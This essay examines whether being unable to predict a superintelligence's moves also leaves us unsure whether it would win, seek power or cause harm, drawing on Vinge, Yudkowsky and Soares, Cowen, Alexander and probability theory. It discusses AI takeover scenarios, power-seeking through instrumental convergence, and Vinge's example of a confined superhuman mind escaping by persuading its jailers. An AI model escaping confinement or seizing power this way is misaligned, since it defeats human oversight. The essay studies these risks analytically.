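# Does Uncertainty About a Smarter Agent's Behaviour Cut Both Ways?

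## The objection and the three predictions it targets

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people at almost every cognitive task, including planning and strategy. Nobody has built one. Some researchers and writers argue that whoever does will probably cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. As part of this argument, they claim that no human could foresee what a superintelligence would do, yet they are also quite confident that it would beat humanity in a conflict. Many newcomers think these two claims contradict each other.

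Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known proponents of the warning, defend both claims in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human player. They could not predict its moves against them, because that would take someone at least as good at chess as the program, but they could easily predict that it would win. They expect that as AIs acting in the wider world get smarter, it will become harder to guess their actions and easier to guess that they will reach whatever outcome they steer toward.

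This defence relies on distinguishing an agent's moves, the particular actions it takes, from the outcome those actions bring about. Critics who raise the symmetric-ignorance objection doubt that this distinction is enough to support the defence. They argue that if we cannot predict a superintelligence's moves, we should be equally unsure whether it would win, seek power or be harmful.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

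An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants only as a means to something else. For someone who studies Russian grammar only to read Chekhov, learning the grammar is an instrumental goal, and they would drop it if they could read him in Russian without it.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A brilliant agent might care about curing disease, winning at chess, or something no human would find worthwhile. The thesis concerns what is possible and does not estimate which goals are likely, a point that people on both sides sometimes overlook.

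Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as survival and resources, serve almost any final goal. An agent that wants to prove theorems and an agent that wants to plant forests will both do better with more energy and equipment, and badly if somebody switches them off. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) states the two theses together, writing that final goals can be completely arbitrary, while instrumental goals are universal and every sufficiently intelligent agent will converge on them. This version is stronger than most of the argument needs.

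A misaligned AI has goals that differ, by a little or a lot, from what its makers or users want. The term covers both an assistant that flatters people slightly too much and a machine whose aims nobody would endorse. The claim that an AI will be misaligned is therefore much easier to support than the claim that it will be a disaster for us.

### Where the claim about moves came from

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In 1962, in his last year of high school, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer, which would include some experiments on chimpanzees. He recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that his younger sister found the plot dull except for the chimpanzee. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story, "Bookworm, Run!", and John W. Campbell, the editor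 of the magazine *Analog*, bought it. Vinge meant to leave the "important" story, with a human hero, until he was famous.

Vinge never published it. When he tried something of the kind, Campbell turned it down and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write this story. An author can write a chimpanzee with roughly human intelligence because the author has human intelligence, but a hero whose mind has gone well past the author's would have to think thoughts that the author cannot. Vinge later described the experience as a plain extrapolation of technology that tipped him into an abyss.

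Over the next two decades he turned the writer's difficulty into a claim about history. In a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, reproduced in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a "singularity", a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He took the word from physics. In a passage that Long Now quotes, Stephen Hawking explains that at a singularity the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that made the idea famous, describes an "opaque wall across the future" that science-fiction writers were the first to hit, and a point past which people must discard their models. In a 2001 interview he made the claim more modestly, saying that the creative impetus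 would no longer come from us, so the future would be "in some sense unknowable".

Later writers on AI drew a narrower and more defensible claim from this and named it Vinge's principle. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work with many pages on AI safety, gives the usual statement that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's exact move in every position, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. You cannot play that well, so you cannot predict all its moves. Its programmers could not either, and this was deliberate, since a program whose every move they could work out unaided would have been no better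 at chess than they were.

The condition about complicated domains matters because in a simple game like noughts and crosses, an ordinary adult already knows the best play, so even a much smarter player couldn't find a good move that would surprise them.

Yampolskiy generalises the Deep Blue argument into a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as the superintelligence, which by definition is smarter than any person. The proof is sound for someone who can predict all the decisions, but it doesn't rule out predicting a few of them. A weak chess player, for example, can often see that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen. Yampolskiy allows for such cases. He claims only that nobody can predict such a system's actions "precisely and consistently", and adds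 that better-than-random statistical forecasts remain possible.

A reader's comment under the Arbital entry also points out that Deep Blue runs an algorithm, so a patient person with enough paper could predict every move by working through the algorithm by hand. The commenter grants that this would take an unfeasible amount of time, and the entry already limits its claim about the programmers to prediction without machine aid. Still, the comment shows that people cannot foresee the moves because they lack the time and skill to work them out, though the moves could in principle be calculated.

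So the principle is much weaker than the wall that Vinge wrote about. In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes at length, the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that unpredictability would hold in general. He thought one could predict with reasonable confidence that a superintelligence would send a wave of colonisation into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several such agents competed, one could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, called it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make useful predictions, and suggested starting with what the laws of physics rule out. Yudkowsky's side takes a similar view, and uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being less sure of a smarter agent's next move while being more sure of the result it will reach.

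### Three predictions, three kinds of support

In chess, "the result it will reach" is a win, and everyone knows beforehand that the program is meant to win. The argument for catastrophe has to predict that a superintelligence would win a conflict with people, that it would seek power in the first place, and that its aims would be harmful to people. These are three separate predictions, and support for one does little to support the others.

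One of Yudkowsky's own examples illustrates this. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay he first posted in October 2008, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive. He notes that this prediction depends on knowing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. If the driver were a superintelligence, its planning ability would follow from the definition, and its knowledge of the city more or less would too. But the definition doesn't specify where the driver wants to go.

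The prediction that the smarter agent would win depends on a comparison of abilities. It requires that there be a contest, that the gap in ability be large, and that such a gap affect who wins that kind of contest. It requires very little about the agent's deeper aims, since anyone in a fight presumably has some reason to win it.

The prediction of power-seeking depends on instrumental convergence, a claim about how means relate to ends that several researchers have tried to formalise. It also assumes that the superintelligence has lasting goals and acts on them, which one could doubt however clever one takes it to be. Superior skill at chess doesn't support this assumption, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov without seeking anything beyond the game.

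The prediction that an AI will have harmful aims needs yet another kind of support, based on how an AI acquires its aims. If orthogonality is true, a sufficiently intelligent agent would not automatically be good, but this shows only that bad aims are possible. To argue that they are likely, one needs an account of how developers shape an AI's goals, how well they can check the result, and how far a goal can stray from what they intended before people are harmed.

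The predictions about power and conflict could also be true without the outcome being bad for people. An AI that shared people's aims might gather a great deal of power and win every conflict it entered, and people might be glad of it. Bostrom's wave of colonisation would spread whatever the agent valued. He treats the agent's values as a separate question, and as something the people who build it could influence.

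Vinge's own essay is an early example of someone holding different views on different predictions. Although he believed in an opaque wall across the future, he was sure that no one could keep a superhuman mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their homes by jailers who thought a million times more slowly. Over a few years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. At that ratio, three years for the prisoner is about a minute and a half for the jailers. He was much less definite about harm. He expected that things could go "pretty bad" and named human extinction as one possibility, but he also thought that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one shaped by violent competition during evolution. He suspected that the new era would not fit human ideas of good and evil.

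### The objection at full strength

You can predict that a strong chess player will beat a weak one without predicting the moves, and that a driver will reach the airport without predicting the route. These examples refute the crude version of the objection, which holds that if you can't predict an agent's actions, you can't predict anything. A critic who knows this will accept both examples but ask how anyone knew what the player and the driver were aiming for.

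People knew Deep Blue's aim because its programmers had written the winning condition into the machine. Yudkowsky knew the aim of the friend who was driving because the two had agreed on a plan and because he has spent his life among human beings. Nobody in either case discovered the aim by reconstructing the agent's reasoning. We might have neither kind of knowledge about a superintelligence. Yampolskiy concedes that in most real-world cases people may know even a system's overall goal only in abstract terms such as "make the world better". Nor would anyone have lived among such systems. The forecaster is left with a model of how such a mind would reason, based on human psychology, economics and game-playing programs and extrapolated to greater intelligence.

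According to Vinge's principle, the forecaster's model of a smarter agent's thinking predicts the wrong moves because the agent notices considerations that the forecaster misses. Such considerations could also change the agent's aims or how it pursues them. It might revise what it wants on reflection, find our reasons for accumulating resources naive, or see a way to get what it wants without conflict. The forecaster can't dismiss these possibilities as far-fetched, because we should expect some of a smarter agent's conclusions to seem far-fetched to us. A forecaster who can't model the agent's thinking well enough to predict its moves shouldn't use the same model to predict its aims.

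The critic can press the objection further against the prediction that a superintelligence will seek power. Yampolskiy proves that nobody can foresee a superintelligence's specific decisions, and a few pages later claims that all such agents will converge on the same instrumental goals. But seeking power means acquiring money, computers, allies or weapons, and those are actions, so predicting it looks like a coarse forecast of what the agent will do. If so, Yampolskiy needs to explain why the coarse forecast is reliable when a detailed one is not.

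Such explanations exist in other fields. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, simple grid programs whose detailed behaviour one can often learn only by running them. Israeli and Goldenfeld built coarser automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of the originals without tracking the small-scale details. So a process can be predictable at a large scale even when its details are not. This does not show that a superintelligence's behaviour is predictable in the same way, and anyone who forecasts that behaviour has to show that it is.

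The critic cannot extend the objection to predictions that never relied on a model of the agent's thinking. In an example Yampolskiy repeats from the Arbital pages, we can be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemical reagents, because that forecast comes from chemistry. The objection is strongest against a prediction supported only by a guess at what the agent would think, and it weakens as other support is added. Whether such support exists has to be settled separately for the predictions of victory, power and harm.

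### The order of the judgements

The first question is what our ignorance would prove if the critic were right about it, since "we cannot tell" might justify even odds, a wide range of odds, or no number at all. The prediction that the agent would win comes next, because it depends least on what the agent wants. The predictions that it would seek power and cause harm both assume that it has lasting aims, so whether a superintelligence would have stable aims comes before them. Power-seeking comes before harm because defenders of that prediction claim it follows from almost any aim, whereas harm depends on which aims the agent has. The next step is to check whether each side has applied its doubts evenly, since someone who expects a harmless superintelligence is also making a forecast. Combining the judgements into a single estimate makes sense only after that check.

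## Working out what the ignorance is supposed to prove

Suppose the critic is right that we know nothing about what a superintelligence would want or whether it would beat us. It isn't obvious what we should then believe. Some people conclude that things will probably be fine, and others that the odds of disaster are even. Others fall back on the rate at which earlier inventions have wiped out humanity, which so far is zero, and some refuse to give a number. All of them start from "we cannot know", but someone who puts the odds of extinction at 50% should be far more worried than someone who thinks things will be fine.

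### "We cannot know, so go ahead"

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made the best-known argument of this kind in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He writes that the printing press enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions, but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he suggests it helped bring about the Wars of Religion. Nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea of these effects, and nobody foresaw what fossil fuels or fire would do either. Cowen generalises that people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but are no good at predicting the medium- or long-term ones. He still thinks anyone redoing world history would take the printing press "in a heartbeat".

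Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" rather than arguing step by step with people who predict that AI will probably destroy humanity. On this view, every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. Extinction is a distant possibility, but so is every other future anyone can imagine, and he thinks we shouldn't be impressed that extinction is on a par with the rest.

Cowen also offers an explanation for why people who discuss the subject at length become gloomier. Destroying is easier than creating, so the case for destruction is quick to state, and he states it in one word, "boom!" Describing in advance how a changed society would hold together is much harder. Cowen invokes Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that much social order comes from many people adjusting to one another with knowledge that no planner has. If Hayek was right, someone who imagines the future from a blank slate will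 easily picture a collapse but struggle to picture the many adjustments that would prevent one.

Cowen concludes that we should go ahead with AI despite this uncertainty. He expects readers to ask whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land, and he replies that staying on the ground isn't an option. Americans have lived through a long period of safety and slow technological change, and he thinks this period is ending whatever anyone decides about AI. He also argues that AI could bring immense benefits and help with other existential risks, and that if Americans wait, they may get a "more Chinese" version of the problem.

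Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, and they wouldn't take that as a reason to relax.

The starship example shows that uncertainty alone doesn't imply safety, but Cowen denied having argued that it does. In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), he called Alexander's account a "gross misrepresentation". He complained that Alexander had ignored his critical point, that all this is happening anyway, along with the China argument, historical reasoning, Hayek, and Knightian uncertainty, which applies when there is no basis for assigning odds, unlike risk, where the odds are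 known. Alexander later said in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* that he had replied to this too, and that they were partly arguing about whether he had misunderstood Cowen's original post.

Cowen could fairly object that his conclusion, "take the plunge", depends on his claims that nobody can stop AI and that China would not wait. If those claims are true, going ahead might be the best choice even at a high risk of disaster. But because this part of his argument could hold even if the risk is high, it doesn't show how large the risk is.

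Cowen's remark about distant possibilities does concern the size of the risk, and Alexander's criticism of it is right. The problem is the word "specific". Any specific game of chess against Stockfish, written out move by move, is extremely unlikely, but Stockfish is close to certain to win because it wins nearly all of those games. Likewise, suppose there are a thousand specific futures with AI, each with a probability of 0.1%. If people die out in three hundred of them, the probability of extinction is 30%, even though each of those futures is a distant possibility. To show that the risk is low, Cowen would need to argue that few of the futures end in extinction, which doesn't follow from each one being unlikely.

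Cowen's point about "boom!" is better, because people probably find collapse easier to imagine than gradual adjustment, and anyone who estimates a risk by listing scenarios should correct for that. But he doesn't say how large the correction should be. He also starts from the claim that destruction is easier than creation, and if that's true, some of the pessimism is accurate. Societies have survived anyway, largely because people worked to keep them going. The two sides disagree about whether that work would still be enough if something more capable than people were working toward a different end.

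In a reply to Cowen on the website For Our Posterity, the writer disputes his generalisation that no one can predict such things. The writer says that Cowen had also called recent AI progress unpredictable, and that the people who did predict it are the ones now worried about controlling AI. This is some evidence against "no one", but less than it seems, because predicting that AI systems would improve is much closer to the short-term forecasting Cowen allows than predicting what a superintelligence would do to the world. Cowen makes forecasts about capability himself. According to the Cato Institute, he signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could bring both great riches and large-scale job losses.

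### Even odds, and how to divide the cases

Alexander thinks that if you are totally uncertain whether a claim is true, you should give it a probability of 50%. His example is the question "Are bloxors greeblic?", where you have no idea what either word means. Anyone who gives a different number must have some reason for it, and can't claim to be just reporting their uncertainty.

He is relying on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works well for a die, whose shape favours none of its six faces, so each gets a probability of 1/6. If *n* cases are equally probable and *k* of them are harmful, the probability of harm is *k/n*.

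With a superintelligence, nothing plays the part of the six faces. Someone has to decide what the cases are, and the answer changes with the decision:

| How the outcomes are listed | Cases | Harmful cases | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful; not harmful | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Harmful; beneficial; little changes | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Harmful; 99 different harmless futures | 100 | 1 | 1/100 |
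| 99 different kinds of harm; not harmful | 100 | 99 | 99/100 |

Nobody learned anything about AI between the first row and the last. The probability moved from 1/2 to 1/100 and then to 99/100 because someone spent more time describing one side or the other.

Alexander sees this problem in the hundred-item list, one of his attempts to make sense of Cowen's remark about distant possibilities. In his list for the starship, the aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion, or buy uranium and leave, and with enough ingenuity he can push the chance that they kill us below 0.5%. He objects that the items aren't equally specific or likely. One item has aliens whose religion obliges them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years, which obviously shouldn't count as much as "the aliens want to study us". But "harmful" and "not harmful" may not be equally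 specific or likely either, so his objection also applies to the two-item list that gives 50%.

His bloxors example hides this, because someone who doesn't understand the words can't tell whether being greeblic is common or rare. We do understand the words "a superintelligence kills everyone". Nobody knows what a superintelligence would do, but no one would give a 50% chance to the claim that it will paint the Moon purple, since that is one very specific result out of an enormous number. Extinction could be like that, or it could be more like Stockfish winning, which many different games lead to. To decide which, we have to know something about how superintelligences behave.

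The same difficulty appears when there is a natural scale to measure along. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between zero and one metre long, and you know nothing else. If you spread your uncertainty evenly over length, the probability that the next cube has a side of half a metre or less is 1/2. If you spread it evenly over volume, the probability is 1/8, because a cube with half-metre sides has a volume of an eighth of a cubic metre. Your ignorance gives you no reason to choose one quantity over the other. John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle of indifference, tried to repair it by restricting it to cases that cannot be split further into cases of the same kind. That restriction suits the faces of a die, but you can always split a description of the future by adding detail.

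Giving 50% to every yes-or-no question leads to inconsistent probabilities. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance each to a superintelligence killing everyone, making almost everybody richer and healthier, and changing very little. At most one of these can happen, yet the probabilities add up to 150%. If they pay 50 cents for a bet on each outcome that returns $1 if it wins, they spend $1.50 and get back at most $1. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

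Assigning even odds also gives different answers depending on whether one asks about the disaster all at once or in stages. A critic might assign 1/2 to a superintelligence seeking power, 1/2 to its winning if it did, and 1/2 to its aims being harmful if it won. A disaster that requires all three then has a probability of 1/8. If the critic had assigned even odds to the disaster directly, its probability would have been 1/2.

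Alexander himself puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, after what he describes as a lot of thought. He uses the 50% figure to challenge people who claim total ignorance but give a small number. The challenge is reasonable, since they must have based the small number on something. But total ignorance doesn't support 50% either, because that figure depends on how one divides the cases. The same dependence is a problem for counting arguments, which infer that an AI's aims would probably be bad from the number of bad aims it could have.

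### Which base rate to go back to

Past cases are a more natural source for a small number. A sensible forecaster starts from the base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases, and moves away from it only as far as the evidence requires. In another reading of Cowen that Alexander considers, the argument is that possible threats to humanity's survival almost never wipe it out, so if we are too uncertain to have strong arguments about AI, we should stay close to "almost never".

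Alexander replies to Cowen with two rival base rates. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none killed humanity, so the rate for inventions is about 0%. But a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, as when *Homo erectus* followed *Homo habilis*, and he says the successor wiped out its predecessor each time. That makes the rate for successor species about 100%. He borrows the name "reference class tennis" for trading base rates like this. He thinks each side needs to argue for its own reference class, and that Cowen hasn't.

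Neither record justifies a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. A standard correction for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one to the number of times the event happened and two to the number of trials. This gives 1/102, or about 1%, for inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the dozen successor species. (The rule starts by treating every underlying rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so it also relies on the principle of indifference.) Suppose someone then produces a good argument for the danger, one we would be ten times as likely to come across if the danger were real than if it were not. By the ordinary rule for updating odds, a person who started at 1% should move to about 9%, and a person who started at 93% should move to about 99%. Even a fairly strong argument leaves them nearly as far apart as before, because most of their disagreement comes from the choice of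 class.

Both classes have serious defects. If an invention had killed everybody, nobody would be here to count it, so any living person would find a record of zero extinctions, however dangerous inventions were. The record of smaller disasters doesn't have this problem, and it is mostly reassuring. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, conclude from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. That is probably the best use of the class of inventions, but it applies to superintelligence only if people would still control it, and whether they would is a large part of the dispute.

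The successor species are a worse guide than Alexander's round number suggests. His dozen cases all belong to one family of apes, so they aren't independent trials. In some of them the older species may have gradually evolved into the newer one, and our own species interbred with the Neanderthals as well as replacing them. None of these species designed its successor. The rate is also very different in a wider class of species. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, answering the claim that a more intelligent species can always dominate a less intelligent one, pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but couldn't easily control or destroy the mice around them. Most pairs of species are like this. The commenter thought that human intelligence was different in kind, and that nobody had shown that AI would make another such jump.

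Choosing between these classes means deciding whether a superintelligence would be more like a printing press, a new species of human, or a chimpanzee among mice. The reasons one can give for each comparison concern what a superintelligence would be able to do and whether it would have aims of its own. Choosing a base rate therefore requires some answers to those questions, and someone who already had good answers would hardly need the base rate.

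In another version of this view, the danger counts as negligible until somebody proves it. Alexander compares this to the early days of the coronavirus, when, by his account, doctors found no study of whether the virus spread between humans and announced that there was no evidence that it did. The lack of evidence meant very little because nobody had checked.

In Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023), Cowen looked for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk from advanced AI is fairly high, and found none. He argued that if the chance of catastrophe were 99%, 80% or even 30%, someone should be able to model the basic mechanics, and people who believe the whole world is at stake should be obsessed with doing so. But he added that the lack of a model doesn't make the claims wrong. Cowen then reprinted a comment on Marginal Revolution (2023) by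 Richard Ngo, who worked on the governance team at OpenAI. Ngo agreed that researchers worried about AI had not tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers, but doubted that a formal model would clarify much.

The lack of a model counts against a claim to the extent that people would have built one if the claim were true. Cowen is right that this gives some reason to distrust very high estimates of the risk. The lack of a model is weaker evidence for very low estimates, because nobody had a peer-reviewed model showing that superintelligence would be safe either.

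### Declining to give a number

Alexander complains that Cowen never gives a percentage. "Distant possibility" could mean 33%, or the 5–10% that Alexander takes to be the median AI researcher's view, or 1%, and he suspects that the phrase is vague on purpose. In an interview quoted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen says he has never been convinced that AI will "rise up and destroy the world", which rules out little besides near-certainty. But one might refuse to give a percentage on principle, because if this is Knightian uncertainty, any percentage would be made up.

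In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Karl Popper gave the classic argument that we can't predict the future course of history. The growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and we can't predict what we will know, because if we could, we would know it already. The physicist David Deutsch has developed this into a general warning against prophecy, by which he means forecasting events that depend on knowledge nobody has created yet. Popper's argument closely resembles Vinge's principle, with our own later discoveries in place of the smarter agent's moves. A superintelligence would presumably create a great deal of new knowledge, so its effects are a particularly clear example of what Popper argued we can't predict.

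Like Vinge's principle, though, Popper's argument has limits. He thought science could still predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. "If someone builds a superintelligence whose aims conflict with ours, it will win" is a prediction of this form. It might be false, but it is compatible with Popper's argument. The argument does imply that we can't predict what weapon the superintelligence would use if the weapon depends on physics that nobody has discovered.

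Another argument is that beliefs don't have to come with numbers at all. Many people who write about AI risk hold that a rational person has a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, in every claim. *The Credence Assumption*, by a machine-learning researcher, traces this view to a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. Cox showed that degrees of belief must behave like probabilities if each belief has a strength given by a single real number, your belief in *not-P* depends only on your belief in *P*, and your belief in *P and Q* depends only on your belief in *Q* and your belief in *P* given *Q*. The researcher rejects the first assumption, quoting the mathematician Kevin Van Horn, who notes that it implies that for any two claims, either one is more plausible or they are equally plausible. A reasonable person might have no answer when asked whether it is more likely that a superintelligence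 would destroy us or that there was once life on Mars, and it wouldn't follow that they think the two are equally likely.

The researcher goes too far in saying that Dutch book arguments also rest on Cox's theorem, since Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti worked out those arguments before Cox published his theorem. But the arguments do make a closely related assumption, that for any claim there is a price at which you would willingly take either side of a bet. Someone who would buy a bet on extinction at 1 cent in the dollar and sell one at 60 cents, but would do neither at the prices in between, has no such price, and that alone doesn't let anyone build a Dutch book against them.

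That person has what philosophers and statisticians call an imprecise probability, here a range from 1% to 60%. The statistician Peter Walley, who worked out a general theory of such ranges, argued that they represent ignorance better than a single number does. They avoid the problem of how to divide the cases, because complete ignorance about harm is a range from 0 to 1 whether the list of outcomes has two items or a hundred. But someone who starts with the full range can hardly learn anything. If a good argument multiplies the odds by ten, every starting probability strictly between 0 and 1 goes up, but some were arbitrarily close to 0 and others arbitrarily close to 1, so the new range still runs from 0 to 1. A person who wants evidence to matter has to start with a narrower range, and they need a reason for where it ends.

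### Deciding without a number

*The Credence Assumption* describes a way to make decisions without giving probabilities. Its author reports making important decisions by talking to people, brainstorming and getting advice, and follows Deutsch in thinking that the most important part is coming up with new options. Criticism then weeds out the bad ones. For example, if you tell your family that you plan to start drinking and driving, they will talk you out of it, and their objections won't be arbitrary.

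People often decide this way, and thinking of a better option improves a decision. But the family objects to drunk driving because it often kills people, and they would worry less about a hobby that killed one person in a billion. They are using a rough idea of how likely the harm is, even if they never put a number on it. Critics of a plan to build superintelligence have to do the same, since one can imagine nearly any plan ending badly.

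A range of probabilities can be enough to justify a precaution. Suppose one costs a thousandth as much as the disaster it would prevent. It is worth taking if the probability of disaster is above one in a thousand, so someone whose range is 1% to 60% should take it without narrowing the range. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 1%, and they should still take it, though at the bottom of their range they would only break even. Ngo made this point informally in his comment to Cowen. He thought that people who find the danger credible would agree that investigating it is a priority, "whether or not their credences are more like 10% or more like 90%". Cowen agrees about the cheap measures. Despite his agnosticism, he supports constructive work on alignment and has helped to fund it.

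*Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* applies a similar idea to the debate itself. It advises people worried about AI to make claims that others can engage with even if they disagree about how much Knightian uncertainty there is, such as "This deserves more research." If the claim is instead "We will almost certainly die," a listener who thinks nobody could know that will reject the method before looking at the reasons.

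The decision is harder for measures that would themselves do a lot of harm, such as halting AI development. If halting did a fifth as much harm as the disaster, it would be worth doing at a 60% probability of disaster but not at 1%, so the range alone wouldn't settle the matter. Some theorists would allow any choice that is best at some point in the range, which permits both halting and going ahead. Others, following the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, would judge each option by the worst probability in the range. This rule need not favour halting, because not building AI has a worst case too. Cowen thinks that AI could protect us from other existential risks and that holding back would hand the lead to China. The decision depends heavily on whether the range is nearer to 1% or to 60%, and nobody can narrow it without looking at the evidence for the particular predictions.

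## Judging whether it would win

Suppose a superintelligence is already in conflict with humanity, for whatever reason, and nobody can foresee its moves. It isn't obvious how anyone could be confident of the result.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes a thought experiment in which you play chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, write down a probability for every legal move. Your probabilities can be well calibrated even if you are bad at chess. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each 5%, exactly one of the 20 will happen, so the moves you call 5% likely happen 5% of the time. A better player would rule out some moves and put more probability on the others, but by Vinge's principle even that player couldn't predict Deep Blue's move every time.

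Suppose you play a player called RandomBlue instead of Deep Blue. RandomBlue draws each move at random from the probabilities you would have assigned to Deep Blue's moves. On every turn, your forecast of the move is the same as it would be for Deep Blue, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

RandomBlue has only the chess knowledge you put into the probabilities, and it uses that knowledge badly. You would play the best move you could find, but RandomBlue plays that move only some of the time. Suppose that on each turn you give a total of 5% to moves that look like blunders, because one of them might be a strong move that Deep Blue has found and you haven't. RandomBlue will then play an apparent blunder on an average of one turn in 20, whether or not the move works. Over 40 turns, the chance that it plays at least one is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. If your forecast is good,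 Deep Blue also plays apparent blunders on about one turn in 20, but it plays them on turns when they work.

The two forecasts are the same at every turn, but they leave out how each player chose its move. When you give a 5% probability to a queen sacrifice by Deep Blue, you are estimating the chance that the sacrifice is the strongest move.

A chess player who can't work out where the moves lead can still know which side is stronger, and that is separate information about the result. The rules fix the result of any sequence of moves, so beliefs about the moves would settle beliefs about the result for someone who could follow every possible game to its end. As a footnote on If Anyone Builds It points out, nobody can do that, including Stockfish.

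The same reasoning explains why a surprising move by a stronger player is good news for that player. Deep Blue plays the move that it calculates has the best chance of winning. If you expected move *x* and it plays *z*, it rated *z* above *x*. Perhaps *x* was worse than you thought, but *z* also had to beat every other move, so the most likely explanation is that *z* is much better than you realised, and you should expect to lose sooner. When RandomBlue surprises you, it has probably drawn a move that you were right to think was poor, so you should expect to win sooner.

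You can assume that a surprising move is a good one only if you already trust the opponent's strength. People trusted Deep Blue because they had seen it play. Suppose you think there is one chance in 1,000 that the program has a fault and is choosing at random among 30 legal moves. It then plays a move that a working program would play one time in 1,000. A faulty program would play it one time in 30, so the probability of a fault rises from 0.1% to about 3%, and you should still assume that the move is good. But if you had put the chance of a fault at 10%, the same move would raise it to about 79%, and you should be pleased.

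### How sure a rating can make you

Suppose you can narrow a strong program's choices to three equally plausible moves on every turn. Over 40 turns it could play any of 3^40 sequences of moves, without counting your replies, so your chance of naming all 40 moves in advance is about one in 10^19.

You can forecast the result of a chess game from the two players' Elo ratings, which are calculated from their past games, even if you have practically no chance of predicting the moves. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains that a player with a 400-point lead should be ten times as likely to win as to lose. In notes from the University at Buffalo, the formula gives 0.76 for a 200-point lead. For an 800-point lead it gives 100/101,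 or about 0.99, which is what a player scores by winning 99 games in a hundred and losing one, so you can be 99% sure of the result.

The Elo curve is less reliable for large rating gaps. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* notes that even a player with a lead of 500 or 600 points should expect to give up at least one draw in ten or twenty games, and that the rating calculations treat any lead above 400 points as exactly 400. But the record of people against the best programs is about as one-sided as the formula suggests. According to *Just how good are modern chess computers*, by 2016 no human had won a game against a top program in almost a decade.

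The ratings work because chess players can be placed roughly along a line by skill. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a short story about a small-town chess club, a weak player gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting master rated 2400. A young woman tells him that he would need a rating of 2330 for that. She explains that if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, then the first will probably beat the third. She adds that chess didn't have to be like this. People discovered the pattern by recording a great many games.

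### Easy calls and hard calls

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide forecasts into "hard calls" and "easy calls". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the details of how things will play out as hard calls and the overall direction as an easy one. Quirk's review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of their examples. Nobody can say which lottery numbers you will choose or which will come up, but you almost certainly won't win. An ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can say where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later.

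These forecasts are safe because almost every path ends the same way. In a lottery where players choose six numbers out of 49, there are 13,983,816 combinations, and one wins the jackpot. The machine mixes the balls so that each combination is equally likely, so counting them gives the right probability. The molecules in the glass also move without aiming at anything, and nearly all the arrangements they could reach are liquid water.

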